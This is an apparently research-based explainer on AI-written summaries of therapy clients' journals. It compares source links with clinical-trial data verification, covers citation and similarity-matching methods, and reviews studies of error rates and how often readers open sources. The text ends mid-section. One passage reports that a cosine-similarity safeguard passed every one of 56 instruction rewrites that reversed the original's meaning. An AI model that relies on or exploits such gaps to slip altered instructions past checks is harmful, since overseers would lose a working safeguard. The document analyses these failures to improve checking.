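For each summary, a tool for therapists could log which statements and source links appeared on the screen, which links the therapist opened and when, and which entry each one led to. It needs to log the displayed links as well as the opened ones, because ten openings mean something different in a summary with 12 links than in one with 200. If the tool shows the source when the reader hovers over a mark, as CAIA does, it must log hovering too, or it will undercount the checks.

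A log of which links therapists open would provide evidence that the links alone cannot. If therapists opened 3% of the links in their summaries, they could catch few errors that way, unless they happened to open mainly the links under false statements. A high rate would be less informative, because it would not show how often therapists noticed a mismatch.

The log becomes more useful when someone later discovers an error. In the example, the clinic learned from the client's phone call on Monday that the sentence about the dinner was false. It could then check whether the therapist had opened Tuesday's entry before writing her note on Friday. If she hadn't, a more prominent link might have helped. If she had opened it and missed the contradiction, she might have needed to see the sentence and the entry side by side. A few dozen such cases would give a first estimate of how often therapists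 open the links under *wrong* statements, without planting errors. The estimate would be biased because it would leave out every error that nobody discovered.

Therapists have good reason to object to such a log, since it monitors them as well as the tool. An employer could use it to rank them, and a client's lawyer could use it to argue that a therapist opened two of 20 links and missed the one that mattered. The log would also be sensitive for clients, because a record of someone opening the entry behind a statement about suicidal thoughts reveals something about the client even if it contains none of her words.

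Some of this monitoring exists already. A clinic that follows HIPAA will usually log the opening of a client's record, however the therapist got to it. The log would not usually include which statement she was checking when she opened it. A developer could collect that separately, without therapists' names, and report only totals for each type of statement. Those totals would show whether therapists ever check statements about mood or family. The clinic could not use them to trace an error back to what one therapist did, which some therapists would see as an advantage.

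Clicking for show is harder to prevent. If a clinic expected its therapists to open half of all links, a busy therapist could open ten in 20 seconds and meet the target without reading the entries. Recording how long each entry stayed open would expose the fastest clicking, but a therapist can also leave an entry on the screen without reading it. The counts are most informative when nobody has anything to gain from raising them. Once they become a target, a rise from 10% to 50% could mean that therapists check five times as much, or that they open more links without checking anything.

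## How many errors does checking against source documents find?

Source data verification in clinical trials offers some evidence of how often readers notice a mismatch once they open the right entry, which a log of opened links can't show. It typically changes about 1% of the data or less, and the corrections have rarely altered a trial's main conclusion.

### How a monitor checks one value

Suppose a nurse measures a trial patient's systolic blood pressure as 142 and writes it in the medical record. A coordinator then types 124 into the case report form, on which the hospital reports its data to the trial's organisers. Later a monitor, who entered none of the data, checks a list of items against the record. The monitor notices the mismatch and raises a query, a written question to the hospital. Hospital staff recheck the record and correct the form, and the audit trail keeps both values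 and the time of the change.

Under the European Medicines Agency guideline, the monitor tells the hospital about the error instead of correcting the number, and makes sure that staff date the correction, explain it if necessary, and document who approved it.

Checking against source documents is slow. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial for use* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes a check of a finished trial of an ovarian cancer drug. The manufacturer needed the check for a licence application. Two people typically spent a day or two at each hospital, comparing paper forms with patients' notes. The check produced 3,253 queries, or 6.7 per patient, and took an average of 1.2 days per patient. The main result hardly changed. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed with and without the drug, was 0.57 both before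 and after the check.

### What full checking changes

The largest analysis, *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014), covers 1,168 completed trials. Hospitals in those trials later corrected only 3.7% of the values they had entered, counting corrections made for any reason. Source data verification accounted for about a third of the corrections and changed 1.1% of the data in the median trial.

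The researchers had to infer the reason for many corrections from their timing. They attributed a change to verification if it followed a monitor's query, or if it came soon after a monitor's check and no other query explained it. Some hospitals may have made those changes anyway. The researchers worked for the software company that supplied the data and for drug companies, which would save money if regulators accepted less checking.

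A recent academic study, *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found an even lower rate in I-SPY COVID, a US trial of drugs for severe COVID-19. The trial began without source data verification because monitors couldn't visit hospitals during the pandemic, but a federal funder later asked for it. Monitors checked 340,532 values from 333 patients, which led to 1,234 changes, or 0.36%. The recorded day of recovery changed for nine patients, by a median of two days, and the conclusion about each drug stayed the same. The hospitals helped choose which patients the monitors checked, so they may have offered their tidier records.

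Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, tested directly whether corrections change results. Monitors verified the data of all 533 patients in a British trial and entered them in a second database. The researchers then ran the same analyses on both databases. In this table, 1 means no difference between the treatments and a higher number favours the experimental one:

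| Outcome | Original data | After full checking |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival (hazard ratio) | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Survival without progression (hazard ratio) | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Tumour response (odds ratio) | 2.45 | 1.67 |

The survival results held even though some dates were wrong. Two patients' dates of death differed by 366 days between the databases, presumably because someone typed the wrong year. Such errors affected both treatment groups about equally and largely cancelled out.

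To assess tumour response, someone has to measure tumours on scans and classify the change. For this outcome, the experimental treatment's apparent advantage shrank considerably but remained statistically significant. Most of the reduction arose because the two databases contained different scans, including 125 that only the monitors had found. A statement such as "client is withdrawing from her family" is more like tumour response than a date of death, because it depends on both judgement and having all the relevant entries.

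An unchanged trial result is also a poor measure of how much errors matter in therapy. One wrong year of death has little effect on a result from 533 patients, but a therapist reads about one client, so there are no other patients' data to offset the false sentence about the dinner.

Trial data are also fairly clean before a monitor sees them, because forms restrict what staff can enter and software flags implausible values. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) describe an observational study with few such safeguards, where verification found errors that would have affected the results. AI summaries seem closer to that case. The Stanford summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported statements each. At an error rate of 1.1%, a summary would need more than 200 statements to contain that many. A therapist who checked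 every statement in summaries like these would probably find errors at a much higher rate than a trial monitor does.

Monitors can also find omissions, such as unreported adverse events (medical problems that patients have during a trial). In the analysis by Sheetz and colleagues, hospitals reported 7.5% of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Some of these reports would have arrived even without a check. In I-SPY COVID, verification produced 11 new reports of adverse events, but nine of the events already appeared elsewhere in the trial's data.

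A monitor looks for omissions by reading the medical record and checking whether the form includes everything important. Source links can't help with this because they only connect what is already in the summary to its source.

### Errors that monitors miss

The share of data that changes is not the share of errors that monitors catch. Assuming that every correction is right, the two are related like this:

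share of values corrected = share of values wrong × share of errors caught

If monitors find errors in 1% of values, the true error rate could be 1%, or it could be 4% with monitors catching only a quarter of the errors. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on the quality of source data verification and found none that measured its accuracy against a known truth. They illustrate how hard visual checking is with a children's spot-the-difference puzzle. Although monitors have been checking data for decades, the trial literature has much the same gap as the studies of TheraTrack and MIND.

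Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, re-examined more than three million values from three large trials. They found that 0.27% of values were still wrong where monitors had already checked everything, compared with 0.53% where monitors had checked only part of the data. Every hospital had errors. The researchers estimate that monitors had to verify about 370 values to avoid one error. The error rates may be too low, since the second check could have missed errors too.

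In the British cancer trial, the monitors failed to identify four patients whom the original data had already marked as ineligible, and they missed 35 scans. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that the monitors may have lacked the clinical knowledge to recognise the ineligible patients. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) also list the knowledge needed to interpret medical records among the problems their checkers met. A therapist has an advantage over an outside checker here, because the therapist may know what a client means when she writes that she had "one of my Sundays".

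More checking doesn't necessarily mean fewer serious problems. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned hospitals in 11 trials to full verification for every patient or to a lighter scheme based on each trial's risks. Independent auditors, who didn't know which scheme a hospital had followed, looked for major problems with consent, eligibility, treatment, outcomes or the reporting of serious events. They found at least one major problem for 996 of the 1,618 patients, with no marked difference between the schemes, although monitors had spent 2.7 times as long at the fully checked hospitals.

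One explanation is that many of these problems came from how hospitals ran the trial, which comparing values against source documents does little to fix. To explain similar findings, Hamidi and colleagues suggest that full verification may itself miss so many errors that doing less of it makes little difference. Without measuring the share of errors that full verification catches, it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes.

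### Checking the data that matter most

The I-SPY COVID check cost $6.1 million and took 61,073 person-hours, or about 50 hours per error found. That total includes travel, meetings and training as well as reading records. In the British trial, Tudur Smith and colleagues estimate that verifying the survival data alone cost £21,412. Using the national death register cost about £2,023 and gave nearly the same result.

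Regulators now encourage a more selective approach called risk-based monitoring. The main part of the current international guideline, ICH E6(R3), took effect in the European Union in July 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration released its final version that September (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*).

Under the European Medicines Agency text, a trial's monitoring plan identifies the most critical data, and monitors make sure these match the source. They can check other data by sampling and adjust the sample if they find problems. Monitoring should also look for missing values, outliers and an "unexpected lack of variability". Software can find these by analysing data from all the hospitals together. If one hospital reports almost the same blood pressure for every patient, somebody may have invented the numbers. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite a stroke trial in which central analysis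 was the first method to detect fabricated data on 438 patients that monitors visiting the hospital had missed.

The protocol for a pain treatment trial, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain in patients*, uses this division. Monitors are to verify all the data on consent, eligibility, randomisation, main outcomes and adverse events, but only 20% of everything else.

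The evidence for this approach is fairly good but not conclusive. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of eight studies, combined two large comparisons of risk-based and extensive monitoring. The risk of a major or critical problem was 1.03 times as high with risk-based monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). The two approaches may work equally well, but risk-based monitoring could still be moderately worse.

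Visits by monitors can still find problems that central analysis misses. In one study in the review, monitoring uncovered major or critical problems in 6.4% of patients at hospitals with annual visits and 3.8% at hospitals without them. None of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the validity of the results.

The search for outliers is the hardest part to transfer to therapy because it relies on comparing many patients and hospitals, whereas a therapist has one client's entries. Software could flag a mood rating far from the client's usual range, but it couldn't catch a false sentence about a dinner this way, because there is no usual range to compare it with.

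### Reader, checker and user at once

Like a monitor, a therapist checks text she did not write, but she also needs that text for her next session. A monitor is paid to make comparisons, while a therapist has to take time from planning the session to make them. A monitor must also compare every item on a fixed list, including a blood pressure of 124 that looks normal, whereas a therapist chooses which links to open.

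The order of reading also matters. Lane and colleagues had two data managers fill in new forms from patients' records without seeing the original forms, then compare the two sets. This kept errors on the original forms from influencing how they read the records. It took an average of 51 minutes per patient. A therapist could do the same by reading three weeks of entries and writing her own summary before reading the model's, but then she would hardly need the model's. If she starts with the model's summary, she opens Tuesday's entry already believing that her client cancelled the dinner, and may take "nearly cancelled" as confirmation.

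Monitors also have to record what they reviewed, what they found and what should happen next. This lets a trial's organisers see which hospitals make mistakes and retrain their staff. A therapist who spots a false sentence in a summary can ignore it. That protects her client, but unless she reports the error, the developer won't learn of it and the tool may repeat it for someone else.

### When one sentence condenses twenty entries

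Source data verification tests only whether the reported data match the source. If a nurse misread the gauge and recorded a blood pressure of 142 when it was really 132, a monitor who finds 142 in both the source and the reported data will accept it. Hamidi and colleagues warn against concluding that data are correct because they were all verified against the source.

Trials use a separate activity, source data review, to check whether the records themselves are adequate and whether the hospital followed the protocol. In the company audits that Sheetz and colleagues analysed, 39% of major or critical findings related to source data review and 11% to source data verification. Neither activity can do much to check a patient's own account. In the British cancer trial, the researchers left patients' questionnaires out of their comparison because the questionnaires were themselves the source,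 just as a client's journal is in therapy.

The comparison with trials is weakest on what counts as a match. Anyone can see that 124 and 142 differ. "Client wrote on 14 of 21 days" is nearly as easy to check, because it only requires counting. But "client has been withdrawing from her family since early March" may summarize twenty entries. To check it, a therapist would have to read them all, decide whether an unanswered phone call counts as withdrawal, and look for contrary evidence in entries the model may not have linked.

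The closest equivalent in trials is the reading of scans. In the British trial, 460 scans had a classification in both databases, and the original and verified classifications disagreed for 62 of them (13.5%). For the ovarian cancer trial, the manufacturer had two radiologists assess each patient's scans without knowing the treatment, and a third settle disagreements. Their review raised the hazard ratio from 0.57 to 0.64, whereas checking the forms against patients' notes had left it unchanged.

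The radiologists also had a definition of partial response, which is a decrease of at least 30% in the tumours' combined diameter. Therapists have no such rule for how many unanswered calls amount to withdrawal, so two of them could read the same twenty entries carefully and disagree about whether the summary is right.

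## How are the links made, and which errors can they show?

A clinical trial monitor knows which patient's record belongs with which form, but in a traceable summary a program has to choose the source entry for each sentence, and it can choose wrongly. The language model can cite its sources as it writes, separate software can look for a matching source afterwards, or the developer can require the model to copy out the words it relied on. The method determines what a therapist sees when she clicks a link, and therefore which errors she could catch.

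### Citing while writing

So that the model can cite entries as it writes, the software first gives each one an identifier, such as E17 for Tuesday's journal entry. The developer instructs the model to put an identifier after each statement. For example, the model writes "Client cancelled dinner with her brother" and adds a marker containing E17. When the summary is complete, another program turns the markers into links.

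The model produces the marker as it does the rest of the text, by predicting what is likely to come next. A program can check that entry E17 exists and delete the marker if it doesn't, but the marker alone doesn't show whether E17 supports the sentence. The model writes the claim before it picks an entry, so it may attach whichever entry fits best to a false claim. *C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on training models to cite, describes this approach as efficient, because the model produces the text and citations in a single pass, but dependent on how precisely the model follows the format.

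Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this approach with adding citations to a finished draft. On a set of short factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but supplied 27% of the expected citations. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and supplied 74%. Across all the tests, two library specialists found invented or misdirected citations in 41% of the answers cited during writing and 37% of those cited afterwards. Nearly all the methods used a small model with eight billion parameters, and the questions weren't about patients, so a current clinical tool could have quite different rates. In a therapist's summary, missing citations would show up as sentences without a link.

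### Matching each sentence to its nearest source

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that looks for the sources after the summary is written. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it, scrolled to one highlighted sentence.

To choose that sentence, the software splits the note into sentences and passes each of them, along with the summary sentence, to a second model called all-mpnet-base-v2. This model turns a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and gives similar lists to sentences about similar things. The software then compares the summary sentence's list, *a*, with a source sentence's list, *b*, by computing their cosine similarity:

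cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

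The software links each summary sentence to the source sentence that scores highest. It labels the summary sentence "verified" if that score is at least 0.70 and "unverified" if it is lower, though the reader can still click an unverified sentence. Parambath and colleagues chose 0.70 through clinical review of the matches during development, and acknowledge that they did not validate it statistically. The label "verified" overstates what has been checked, because nobody has yet confirmed that the two sentences mean the same thing.

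Each statement is linked to exactly one sentence from one source note. That may be enough for a statement such as "MRI showed a torn ligament", but a journal can spread what happened over several sentences. Suppose the client in the dinner example wrote, "I texted my brother to cancel dinner. Then I felt guilty and went anyway." The best match for "Client cancelled dinner with her brother" is almost certainly the first sentence, so the software highlights text that seems to confirm the error, and the therapist has to read on to find the contradiction.

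Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 clinicians, from medical students to senior physicians, tried the tool on invented patient charts in sessions of about half an hour. They gave it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and some said it spared them from scrolling through whole notes. Only one of the clinicians worked in psychiatry, and all three authors hold equity in the company that developed the tool.

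Parambath and colleagues did not measure how many errors the clinicians caught or how long checking took, so they write that the study can't determine whether the tool helps clinicians find errors. They had also refined the summaries with clinicians' feedback beforehand, which may have left few errors to find. The score is good evidence that clinicians find one-click checking convenient, which could make them more willing to do it.

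### Why similarity is not support

Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic and nearly all their words. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence stating that funding "may be available" had a similarity score of 0.96 with a version that said "may very well be available". When the researchers negated one of the sentences, the score rose to 0.98, so a contradiction scored as closer to the original than a slightly more confident version did.

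Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working safeguard that relied on such scores. It was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction changed the original's meaning, and it raised an alarm if the similarity between the two fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

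The lowest score among the 56 was 0.83, so all of them would also have passed a threshold of 0.70. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because 15 faithful rewrites scored in much the same range, between 0.87 and 0.99. The safeguard did worst on changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". In a therapy summary, a changed quantity might be "slept four hours" becoming "slept seven hours".

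Click-to-inspect uses a different embedding model, so its scores could differ, and embeddings do capture some meaning. The two best of the nine set-ups that Frias tested could usually tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original. Other researchers have retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on sentence pairs that focus on negation (*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, 2025). But when Frias tried to repair the safeguard, for instance with a better embedding model or a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the results on separately written texts were close to guessing. His test sets were small and came from one project, so his results are better evidence that such checks can fail than of how often they fail.

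This weakness can help a therapist find the source. A sentence that says the opposite of an entry will usually score high against that entry, so the link leads to the evidence against the sentence. Treating the score as proof that the sentence is true is dangerous, because a tool that displayed "verified" beside a false statement would give the therapist a reason not to check the source.

### Quoting the source word for word

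Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested a stricter method on 14 models from six companies. The models answered 222 synthetic clinical questions using guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. After each claim, the model had to add a marker with the name of a guideline section and a short, exact quotation from it.

A program can check a quotation by searching the section for the quoted words. If they aren't there, the quotation is wrong. The researchers allowed for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis in the middle. They then had another language model judge whether the quotation, on its own, supported every detail of the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, the model's judgments agreed with those of two human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

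Where a quotation supported only part of a claim because the claim contained extra details, the researchers also had the judge search everything the model had read for the missing evidence. These are the results for six of the models, as shares of all the claims each one made:

| Model | Exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
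| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models quoted accurately but often quoted too little. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation supported only the aspirin and didn't mention the week. The search raised Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the model had more often left out evidence than made something up. A reader who saw only the quotation couldn't tell these two errors apart.

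Long sentences explain part of the problem because they contain more details to support, but Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models that the quotations must support every point, most improved, but a gap remained.

Of about 7,000 claims with an exact quotation, the judge found only two that contradicted the quotation. That is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues describe their test as close to a best case, because they wrote the questions from the guidelines and knew the answers were there. Guidelines are also much clearer than journals, where a client may leave a thought unfinished.

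A quotation also saves the therapist a click, because the client's words appear beside the claim. But the model sets where the quotation starts and stops, so a quotation can be exact and still mislead. For example, the model could quote "I texted my brother to cancel dinner" as evidence for the cancelled dinner.

### One summary with five faults

Consider an invented client, Nora, who keeps a journal for six weeks, from 2 March to 12 April. Her therapist has also asked for two thought records a week, or 12 in all. The table compares a summary of those six weeks with what its links open and what the entries contain:

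| Summary | What the link opens | What the entries contain |
|---|---|---|
| "Nora completed nine of 12 thought records." | A completed thought record from 6 March | Seven completed records and two unfinished ones |
| "Her sleep has improved." | 11 March: "Slept right through, third night running." | From 25 March, Nora is awake at three most nights |
| "She stopped speaking to her sister Jess after an argument." | 19 March: "Row with Jess about Mum. Not speaking since. I've rung twice and she won't pick up." | Jess stopped speaking to Nora |
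| "She missed a friend's birthday because she feared being judged." | 28 March: "Didn't go to Priya's birthday. Stayed in and watched a film." | No entry gives a reason |
| No statement | No link | On 7 April, Nora writes that she doesn't want to be alive |

The link for the homework total opens a real thought record, but one record can't show that the total is wrong. If the model cited all nine records, the therapist could open each one and find that two have empty columns, though she would probably get the right number faster by counting the forms herself. A tool that attaches only one source sentence to each statement can't cite all nine.

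**Sleep.** This link is more dangerous because it seems to prove the statement. Nora did sleep well that week, and a quotation from the entry would be exact and relevant. But later entries, which the summary doesn't link to, contain evidence against the statement. In TheraTrack, Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the model to report conflicting entries neutrally and not to resolve them. The instruction helps only if the model detects the conflict. If Nora had recorded her sleep every night, a chart would make the decline easy to see.

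Links are well suited to exposing a mistake about which sister stopped speaking to the other, because the entry behind the statement contradicts it. But the therapist has to read the entry to the end. Matching software might highlight only "Row with Jess about Mum", and a model might quote "Not speaking since", which doesn't show who broke off contact. A client who has cut off her sister may need a different conversation in therapy from one whose sister won't answer the phone.

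Such reversals occur in practice. In one of the psychiatric notes that Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues examined, a patient found it hard to set boundaries with a mother who visited daily. GPT-3.5 rewrote the note to say that the patient's father had this difficulty. The psychiatrists counted mistakes in 20 rewritten notes and found errors of this type in eight. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from a tool that drafts notes from recorded appointments. The tool listed an anxiety medication under the patient's name, although the patient's spouse was taking it.

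In the missed birthday example, the entry confirms that Nora stayed at home, which makes it easy to accept the rest of the sentence. To catch the error, the therapist has to notice that the entry gives no reason for staying at home. This is hardest when the invented reason fits what she already believes. If she is treating Nora for social anxiety, fear of judgement will sound right, but Nora may have been exhausted or too low to go out.

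Speculation was by far the most common error in the rewritten psychiatric notes, accounting for 55 of the 134 errors and appearing in 19 of the 20 notes. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to write with empathy, which may have encouraged it to elaborate. But stronger models can invent reasons too. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary in which GPT-4 stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A link to that consultation would have confirmed the increase and let a careful reader see that the stated reason was false.

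The summary's most serious fault is an omission, so there is no link for the therapist to open. She could check every link in the summary, catch the false statements about Jess and the birthday, and still not learn that Nora had written in her 7 April entry about not wanting to be alive. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, argues that omission may be the most dangerous error in forensic psychiatry reports, because a report can still be fluent and seem balanced when an important fact is missing. Links could make such a summary seem even more complete, since every sentence appears to have a source.

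A fixed heading for risk doesn't necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues instruct TheraTrack's model to write "No data" under its heading for risk alerts if it finds no warning signs. If the model overlooked the entry from 7 April, the therapist would see "No data" where the warning should have been. She might conclude that Nora had written nothing worrying, and there would be no link to an entry.

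Nora's entry was at least explicit. According to *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, mental health notes often convey safety-critical information indirectly, through negation or in ways that depend on context. If a client writes "they'd all manage fine without me" in the middle of a paragraph about her sister's wedding, a model can easily summarise the paragraph as about the wedding.

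AI summaries can also easily omit facts about what has not happened. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, a patient described changing antidepressants and said he had never had psychotherapy or inpatient treatment. The AI report included the medication change but omitted the lack of previous psychotherapy or inpatient treatment, which the human report included.

### How common each error is

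Omissions are also among the most common errors. François Grolleau and colleagues collected physicians' feedback on 100 drafts from the Stanford pilot of MedAgentBrief, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize hospital stays. The physicians reported omissions in 25 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 drafts had no potential for harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford's own account of the study (2026) describes the summaries as safe.

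The true error rates may be higher. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, and they may have left some summaries unused because of poor quality. They could also report only the errors they noticed. A systematic check will usually find more. In one such check, Shah and colleagues found an average of 0.73 hallucinations per summary in ChatEHR, though that is a different tool.

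Omissions far outnumbered hallucinations in the pilot, but inaccuracies, which links can expose, were nearly as common as omissions. Links could therefore have helped with roughly as many of these drafts as they would have left with omissions.

Other studies, several of which Hudon brings together, have also tended to find more omissions than hallucinations. Taylor and colleagues had physicians assess 356 AI-drafted notes from their own appointments in the summer of 2024. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers two older models and 100 emergency visits. The table gives the share of texts with at least one error of each type:

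| Text | Model | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of hospital stays | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 25% |
| Notes from recorded appointments | Not named | 11.5% | 18% |
| Summaries of emergency visits | GPT-4 | 42% | 47% |
| Summaries of emergency visits | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 50% |

The two emergency rows come from the same study, so they allow a fairly direct comparison. Hallucinations fell considerably from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while omissions hardly changed. The other rows fit this pattern, but they involve different texts and counting methods. If the pattern holds for newer models, links will become less useful over time, because omissions, which no link can show, will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

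What counts as an omission is also partly a matter of opinion. Taylor and colleagues counted anything that the physician would have included in the note, so some of the 18% may reflect personal style. Other omissions were plainly serious. One note left out the patient's comments about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

Physicians make these mistakes too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares physician-written and AI-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. According to Hudon's review, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 1.75 omissions per summary and physicians averaged 0.86, while physicians averaged slightly more hallucinations (0.31, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4 Turbo).

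Shemtob and colleagues found a different pattern in general practice. Seven doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records. GPT-4 and one of the other doctors then each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three more doctors from the group rated each summary without being told who had written it. They identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors' summaries. They also judged GPT-4 less likely to leave out something important.

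GPT-4 seems to have achieved this partly by including more. Raters agreed that the text contained nothing superfluous in 92% of ratings of the doctors' summaries, but only 41% of ratings of the AI summaries. The doctors rated their colleagues' summaries higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 versus 7.00, but they guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, so the comparison was hardly blind. The study is also a reminder that a therapist who writes her own summary of six weeks of entries will get things wrong too, and her summary won't have links.

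### What an accurate summary can lose

A summary can also be accurate and complete but too general to help. Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring*, studied this with posts from TalkLife, a peer-support platform. Such posts resemble a client's journal more than hospital notes do. Three graduate students in clinical psychology and several versions of a system based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model summarised 30 users' timelines. The students then rated the summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

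The human summaries scored 3.75 out of 5 for factual consistency, while the two more elaborate versions of the system scored 3.35 and 3.08. The gap was widest in psychological interpretation. Two clinicians who studied four of the timelines closely found that the models occasionally suggested diagnoses that the posts didn't support.

In one case, the model described an important relationship in generic terms. The human summary explained that the person wanted closeness but expected the other person to be hurtful because of an earlier injury, responded with anger, and then turned to self-harm and despair. A therapist could miss this pattern even if everything in the model's description were true.

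The models' summaries of different people also resembled one another more than the human summaries did. On a simple measure of shared words, where 1 means complete overlap, pairs of human summaries averaged 0.28, while pairs from the two elaborate versions averaged 0.47 and 0.48. But the models picked up some relevant details that the students had missed, such as one person's aggressive way of communicating. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so current models may well write more specific summaries. But *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports a similar weakness in a different setting, where models had difficulty capturing personal and emotional information from clinical conversations.

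For Nora, such a summary might read, "Client reports conflict with a family member and low mood." The statement is true, and a link to the entry of 19 March would support it, but the same words would fit many other clients. Even with no error to find, a therapist who opened the link would learn something useful, that Nora had rung her sister twice and got no answer.

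## Do readers open the links and catch the errors?

Most people who read an AI-written answer don't look at its sources. In two large online experiments, members of the public looked at the sources for about one answer in ten and one answer in four, respectively. The main studies of clinicians measure how many errors they miss but not how often they open source links, so any estimate for therapists has to combine evidence from both groups.

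### How often people look at a source

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. Some participants got answers without citations, and others got one or five citations per answer. Each citation appeared as a small number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants saw addresses relevant to the answer, while others saw addresses that the software picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

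Participants checked the citations on 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. Moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check, even if the participant never opened the page, so participants probably read a source for even fewer answers.

Participants also rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for participants' age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations added about 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. The evidence that random citations increase trust is weak, because the increase is tiny and the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten of them.

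When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people who had seen no citations. But they didn't become more suspicious of later answers. If therapists behave the same way, a therapist who finds a link to the wrong journal entry may discount that sentence but keep trusting the rest of the summary.

People looked at sources more often in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025). The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta answered each question. Half of its answers were wrong, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Half of the answers came with links to three real web pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. The researchers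 asked participants not to search the web.

Participants opened at least one link for 318 of the 1,232 answers that had links, or 26%. They differed sharply, as 189 people never opened a link and 45 opened one every time. If therapists differ as much, a clinic where they open a quarter of all links may have a few who check nearly everything and many who check nothing.

Participants opened links about as often for wrong answers (25%) as for right ones (27%), so they weren't directing their checks at the errors. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so participants knew little that would make them suspicious. A therapist who knows her client should be better at spotting which statements to check.

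### What sources did for readers' judgement

Links still helped. This table shows how often Kim's participants accepted Theta's answer when it was wrong:

| Form of the answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Answer with an explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

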